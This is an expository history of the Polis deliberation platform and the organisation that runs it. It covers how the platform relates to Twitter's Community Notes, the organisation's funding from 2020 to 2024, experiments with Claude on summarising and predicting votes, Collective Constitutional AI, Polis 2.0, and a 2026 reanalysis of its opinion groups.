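In a simplified case, μ = 0.5 and each rater has f_u = +1 or −1. If a note appeals only to the first side, the algorithm can set f_n to 0.4 and predict ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, with i_n at 0. If both sides like a note, f_n is 0 and i_n has to be 0.4 to predict 0.9 for everyone. If 80% of the raters belonged to the first side, the partisan note's average rating would be 0.74, but its score, i_n, would still be 0.

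The score has the same purpose as group-aware consensus, and both systems infer people's viewpoints entirely from their votes. But the calculation is different. It doesn't use groups, so the score can't depend on how the software divides people into them.

Twitter's team also tried other approaches before settling on the algorithm. The first version of Birdwatch required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team, the engineer Jay Baxter recalls that they spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They then implemented several kinds of algorithm and chose the one that did best in their tests. Baxter doesn't mention Polis in this answer, but the Polis team could still have helped to shape the goal or suggested one of the algorithms Twitter tested.

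CompDem's own account also changed with the audience. In November 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022) proposed that Twitter extend Birdwatch from misinformation to public deliberation in general. Twitter would choose a topic of local interest, invite a representative sample of users and relevant experts, rank their statements by support across opposing groups, and send the results to officials. The paper opens with a long quotation from Musk and reads as a pitch to him, which gave Megill, Barry and Small a reason to stress Birdwatch's link to Polis. They wrote that Birdwatch "builds on Polis' algorithms, methods and concepts", citing the Twitter engineers' paper, but called Birdwatch's algorithm "novel" in the same paragraph.

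The claim has since entered the academic literature. *Community by Design* (2025) lists inspiring the Community Notes algorithm among Polis's large-scale impacts and cites Wojcik and colleagues, whose discussion of Polis shows only that they knew about it. The statement to Wired would be much better evidence, because it would come from the people who built the system, but the filing only paraphrases it. Polis can reasonably be called an early example of the idea and may well have inspired Twitter's team, but Community Notes does not use Polis's method.

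### Paying for free software

None of this brought in a steady income. The 2024 return also covers earlier years:

| Year | Income | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $11 | Investment income |
| 2021 | $830,474 | $650,000 in gifts, $180,452 in fees for services, $22 in investment income |
| 2022 | $400,169 | $400,000 in gifts, $169 in investment income |
| 2023 | $64,494 | $63,998 in gifts or fees, $496 in investment income |

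The form lists the $63,998 for 2023 as contributions in one place and as receipts from services in another. Even if all of it was fees, services brought in only 19% of CompDem's income over the four years. The rest was almost entirely gifts, which may have come from only a few donors. Cause IQ lists a $650,000 grant from Fidelity's charitable fund, equal to the total of gifts for 2021, and a $250,000 grant from Vanguard's. Both funds pass on money from clients who choose the recipient, so the funds' names don't show who was paying for Polis.

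In 2022, the year of the Austrian, UN and British consultations, CompDem reported no income from services. Conveners may have paid the facilitators who ran the conversations, but the licence and server were free, so they didn't have to pay the people who maintained the software. Megill had argued in 2018 that governments which want open-source tools must help with their upkeep, yet they could use Polis without contributing. There was also too little volunteer work to replace paid maintenance. CompDem thanked volunteers for more than 125 hours of advanced programming in 2022, about three weeks of work for one full-time developer.

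The large gifts of 2021 kept the organisation going for a while. It spent $352,784 in 2022, slightly less than it received. In 2023 spending rose to $536,510, including $379,509 for salaries and benefits, while income fell by more than four-fifths. CompDem covered the $472,016 shortfall from savings. At the end of the year it had $240,923 left, enough for just over five months at the same rate of spending.

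## Language models, new money and Polis 2.0, 2023 to 2026

CompDem was short of skilled labor as well as money, and running a Polis conversation well took many hours of it. Someone had to write good seed statements, moderators had to check each new statement against all the earlier ones for duplicates, and afterward an analyst had to explain the votes to people who had never heard of opinion groups. Polis produces an automatic report, but Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) admitted in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that it stays too close to the raw data for a mayor to use. Writing a readable version took "dozens of hours" per conversation.

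The CompDem team wrote the paper with researchers at Anthropic to find out how much of this work a large language model (LLM) could do. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise and write it. Anthropic makes one called Claude. Until then Polis had ignored the meaning of the statements, because in 2012 the founders did not trust language software with short texts, and results that came only from votes were easier to explain.

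### What Claude could do with a conversation

Most of the tests used a 2018 conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky. CompDem and the local newspaper had asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live, and about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 people took part.

Sorting the statements into topics went well. The first model could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the team fed it the statements in batches and merged the results. Without being asked, Claude arranged the topics in two levels, with housing and transport under infrastructure, for example. The topics matched what the team expected from its own analysis.

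The first summaries were accurate but vague. In one, a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". Then Anthropic released a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and each group's votes. In the new summary, one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other favoured harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues found this far better, but they checked it only against their own analysis of a single conversation, which can't show how often Claude would get a less familiar one wrong. They warned that LLMs invent details and that software is bad at catching them. They proposed showing the summaries to participants and letting them rate how well their group was represented.

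The team also asked Claude for new statements that both groups might support. Claude wrote six, one of which ended with "Our differences make us stronger together." Nobody voted on them. They might well have done better than most human statements, which would be a problem because a platitude can get a high group-aware consensus score without giving a town council anything to act on.

In a large conversation, more than 90% of the cells in the vote matrix can be empty. The most striking result came from using an ordinary language model to predict these missing votes. The team gave it a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. The model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that people agreed with about 90% of the statements to which it gave a 90% chance. A model that always answered with the average rate of agreement would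 also be calibrated, but this one was at least 90% confident in most cases, so it was probably using each person's earlier votes.

Small and colleagues gave their strongest warning about vote prediction. If a model can predict votes, somebody will be tempted to consult it instead of the public. They thought it would be "catastrophic" for deliberation if simulations replaced whole groups of people, and added that a model would be most likely to misrepresent participants whose opinions don't fit the usual political patterns. They also had Claude cast its own votes on the Bowling Green statements. Its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group, and this bias matters if the same model is to summarise both sides.

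The paper reports no experiment on moderation, but it reverses CompDem's earlier advice to remove duplicates and off-topic statements. Small and colleagues now wanted moderators to remove only abuse, because they had seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged the convener's framing. An LLM could hold back possibly hateful statements for a person to review and let the rest through at once. CompDem took a step in this direction in 2024 by connecting Polis to Google's Perspective, a service that flags toxic statements for human moderators, according to the 2024 filing on Siviq.

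### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the paper's Anthropic authors, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, also worked on an experiment that used Polis to decide how an AI should behave. Anthropic published it on 17 October 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. Anthropic trains Claude partly to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's developers had chosen the existing list. For the experiment, they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to ask the public for another.

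The 1,002 participants were a sample of American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company did not track. The team screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could write a statement, a rule that ordinary Polis does not have. They contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 of the statements, removing duplicates and nonsense but also proposals that they thought a constitution could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". CompDem had recommended much lighter moderation that June.

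Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. The total of 1,094 exceeds the number of participants, so the software may have counted some people twice. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and went down the list until it had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score selected was 0.723, which a statement gets with about 85% agreement in each group. Merging similar statements left 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

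*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because a statement could have had 86% support overall and still been left out. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group had agreed with it, its score would have been only 0.60. The cut-off was arbitrary, however. The team chose 95 ideas to keep the training comparable, not because of anything in the votes.

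About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
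| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who compared two models' answers and picked the better one. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on these tests, although they also report that the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially for disability, which fits the public's principles. It also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

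The experiment showed that a Polis conversation can supply principles for training a model. It is less clear whether the trained model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. The participants also never had to say which principle should take priority when two conflict.

In February 2024, TIME reported that Megill, one of Polis's founders, had advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants for democratic input to AI and helped to award $1 million to teams working on deliberation at scale. The grants aimed to find methods that needed less human labour than Polis.

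### The recovery of 2024

CompDem started 2024 close to running out of money and ended it with more than $2 million. Its income that year was $2,383,071, nearly twice the total for the previous four years, and all but $10,516 came from gifts. One gift was $122,555 in cryptocurrency. The public copy of the filing omits the donors' names, so readers can't tell from it whether any AI company gave money.

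CompDem reported no income from services that year, although it was working with a unit of Google. The recovery therefore did not solve the old problem that users of Polis rarely pay for it. But spending rose only slightly, to $548,914, and at that rate the $2,075,080 in net assets would last almost four years.

Megill, unpaid in the earlier records, was now the full-time executive director and president, with a salary of $113,495. The other two board members, both unpaid, were Jeremy Howard and Ted Suzman, a co-author of the 2023 paper. Small, Barry and Shaw no longer appeared among the officers and directors.

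### Bowling Green again

CompDem returned to Bowling Green for its project with Jigsaw, the Google unit. After a pilot in 2024, residents of the town and the surrounding Warren County submitted ideas about the county's future in the main consultation, BG2050, which ran for 33 days in February and March 2025. CompDem reported 7,890 participants, 3,940 unique ideas and more than a million votes in its filing.

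That is about four times as many people as in 2018. They cast an average of at least 127 votes each, about four times the median in Gelauff's study. A small number of very active voters can raise an average like this, but the total is still impressive for a local consultation. Because 127 votes cover only about 3% of the 3,940 ideas, the choice of which statements to show people mattered a great deal.

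The filing has no breakdown of participants by age, income or politics. Residents who spend an hour on a consultation may want different things from those who don't, so a large turnout does not show that the participants were representative. Anthropic's experiment had an eighth as many participants, but they were probably more representative of its population because the researchers had recruited a balanced sample.

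### Polis 2.0

Megill launched Polis 2.0 at TICTeC 2025, a civic technology conference. The page with mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* lists his talk as "Pol.is 2.0 sneak preview", so the new version was probably not finished. *Designing Future Democracies*, the home page of the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project, has a 2025 copyright notice but doesn't mention version 2.0.

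The 2023 paper had set out what Polis could gain by taking the meaning of statements into account. The basic tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that an LLM calculates for a text, so that texts about similar things have similar numbers. With embeddings, the software can gather statements into topics by itself. Small and colleagues wanted to use this in three places:

- **Routing.** The software could avoid showing somebody the same idea five times in different words, and give new topics a better chance.
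- **The map.** Twenty near-identical statements about one issue now pull the axes towards that issue. The software could give each of them less weight.
- **Reports.** An LLM could summarise the votes topic by topic and cite the statements behind each claim.

However, the team found that a statement and its opposite have almost the same embedding, since "build more bike lanes" and "build no more bike lanes" are about the same topic. The software would still need votes to tell them apart. Routing that adapts to each person would also break Polis's long-standing rule that everyone has the same relative chance of getting a given statement at any moment. One opinion group might then see a statement more often than another, which would make the overall totals hard to interpret.

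The case for automating all this rests on scale. In its short definition of Polis, CompDem says that a conversation can currently take up to hundreds of thousands of participants and "conceivably" millions. This is the software's expected capacity, and even Aufstehen's conversation was far smaller. In its filing for 2024, CompDem reported just over 600,000 participants on pol.is in its whole history, with 15.8 million votes, or about 26 each. A single conversation with hundreds of thousands of people would therefore be comparable in size to all earlier conversations on the main server combined.

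The 600,000 leaves out everyone who used a separate copy, such as Aufstehen's supporters, so the worldwide total is higher, but working out how much higher would require records held by many organisations. Governments kept adding copies in these years. Gelauff lists one at Britain's Department for Education and one for a state project in Hawaii on economic recovery. Others were moving away from CompDem's code. Voxit, Finland's national version, began as a copy of Polis, but by August 2026 it used Red Dwarf, an independent program that recalculates the opinion groups in its own way.

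### How much of the result comes from the software

Gelauff's study, from August 2026, is the broadest check so far on what Polis reports. He took the final votes from 112 conversations and used the standard procedure to recalculate the number of opinion groups in each from scratch. He got the same number as Polis had reported in 70 conversations, a higher number in 33 and a lower one in 9.

The difference arises because the live software builds each new map on the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which the votes arrived. The exported data contains only the last state, so nobody can reconstruct the earlier steps. Gelauff claims only that the same votes can support a different picture, not that his counts are better.

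This matters for consensus because the score multiplies together the agreement rates of all the groups. Suppose 90% of one group and 75% of another support statement P, while 90% and 72% support statement Q. Ignoring the small correction for few votes, P scores 0.675 and Q 0.648, so P ranks higher. Now suppose a new calculation splits the second group into equal halves. Everyone in one half agrees with P but only 50% of the other half do, while Q has 72% support in both. P falls to 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Q to 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.47, so Q now ranks higher even though nobody has changed a vote.

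Routing favors agreeable statements, but it can't create support for them. If a statement scores highly after many votes, the people who saw it in each group did tend to agree with it. Routing can, however, leave other statements with few votes and make a conversation feel more harmonious than the full set of statements would.

How much routing matters depends on the convener. Gelauff found 48 conversations in which the typical participant voted on a median of 93% of the statements, so routing mostly changed the order in which people saw them. In 64 others, which had many more statements, the median was 15%, and routing decided which ones people saw. Bowling Green, with its thousands of ideas, clearly resembles the second group.

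From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown next. This disabled the whole routing formula, including its preference for agreeable statements, so consensus results from this period are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The bug may have affected the last weeks of the Bowling Green consultation, which closed in March 2025.

Gelauff thinks the mistake could help show whether routing explains why people agree with most of what they see on Polis. If it does, conversations from those sixteen months should show less agreement. He has not yet made the comparison, which requires knowing which conversations ran on the faulty code. He also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that tested Polis's output more directly. People in a nationally representative sample read summaries produced by several methods. They felt better represented by one based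 on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining preferences, than by the one from Polis.

He advises conveners to decide on a moderation policy before they start, write it down, and run their own analysis of the complete votes after the conversation closes.
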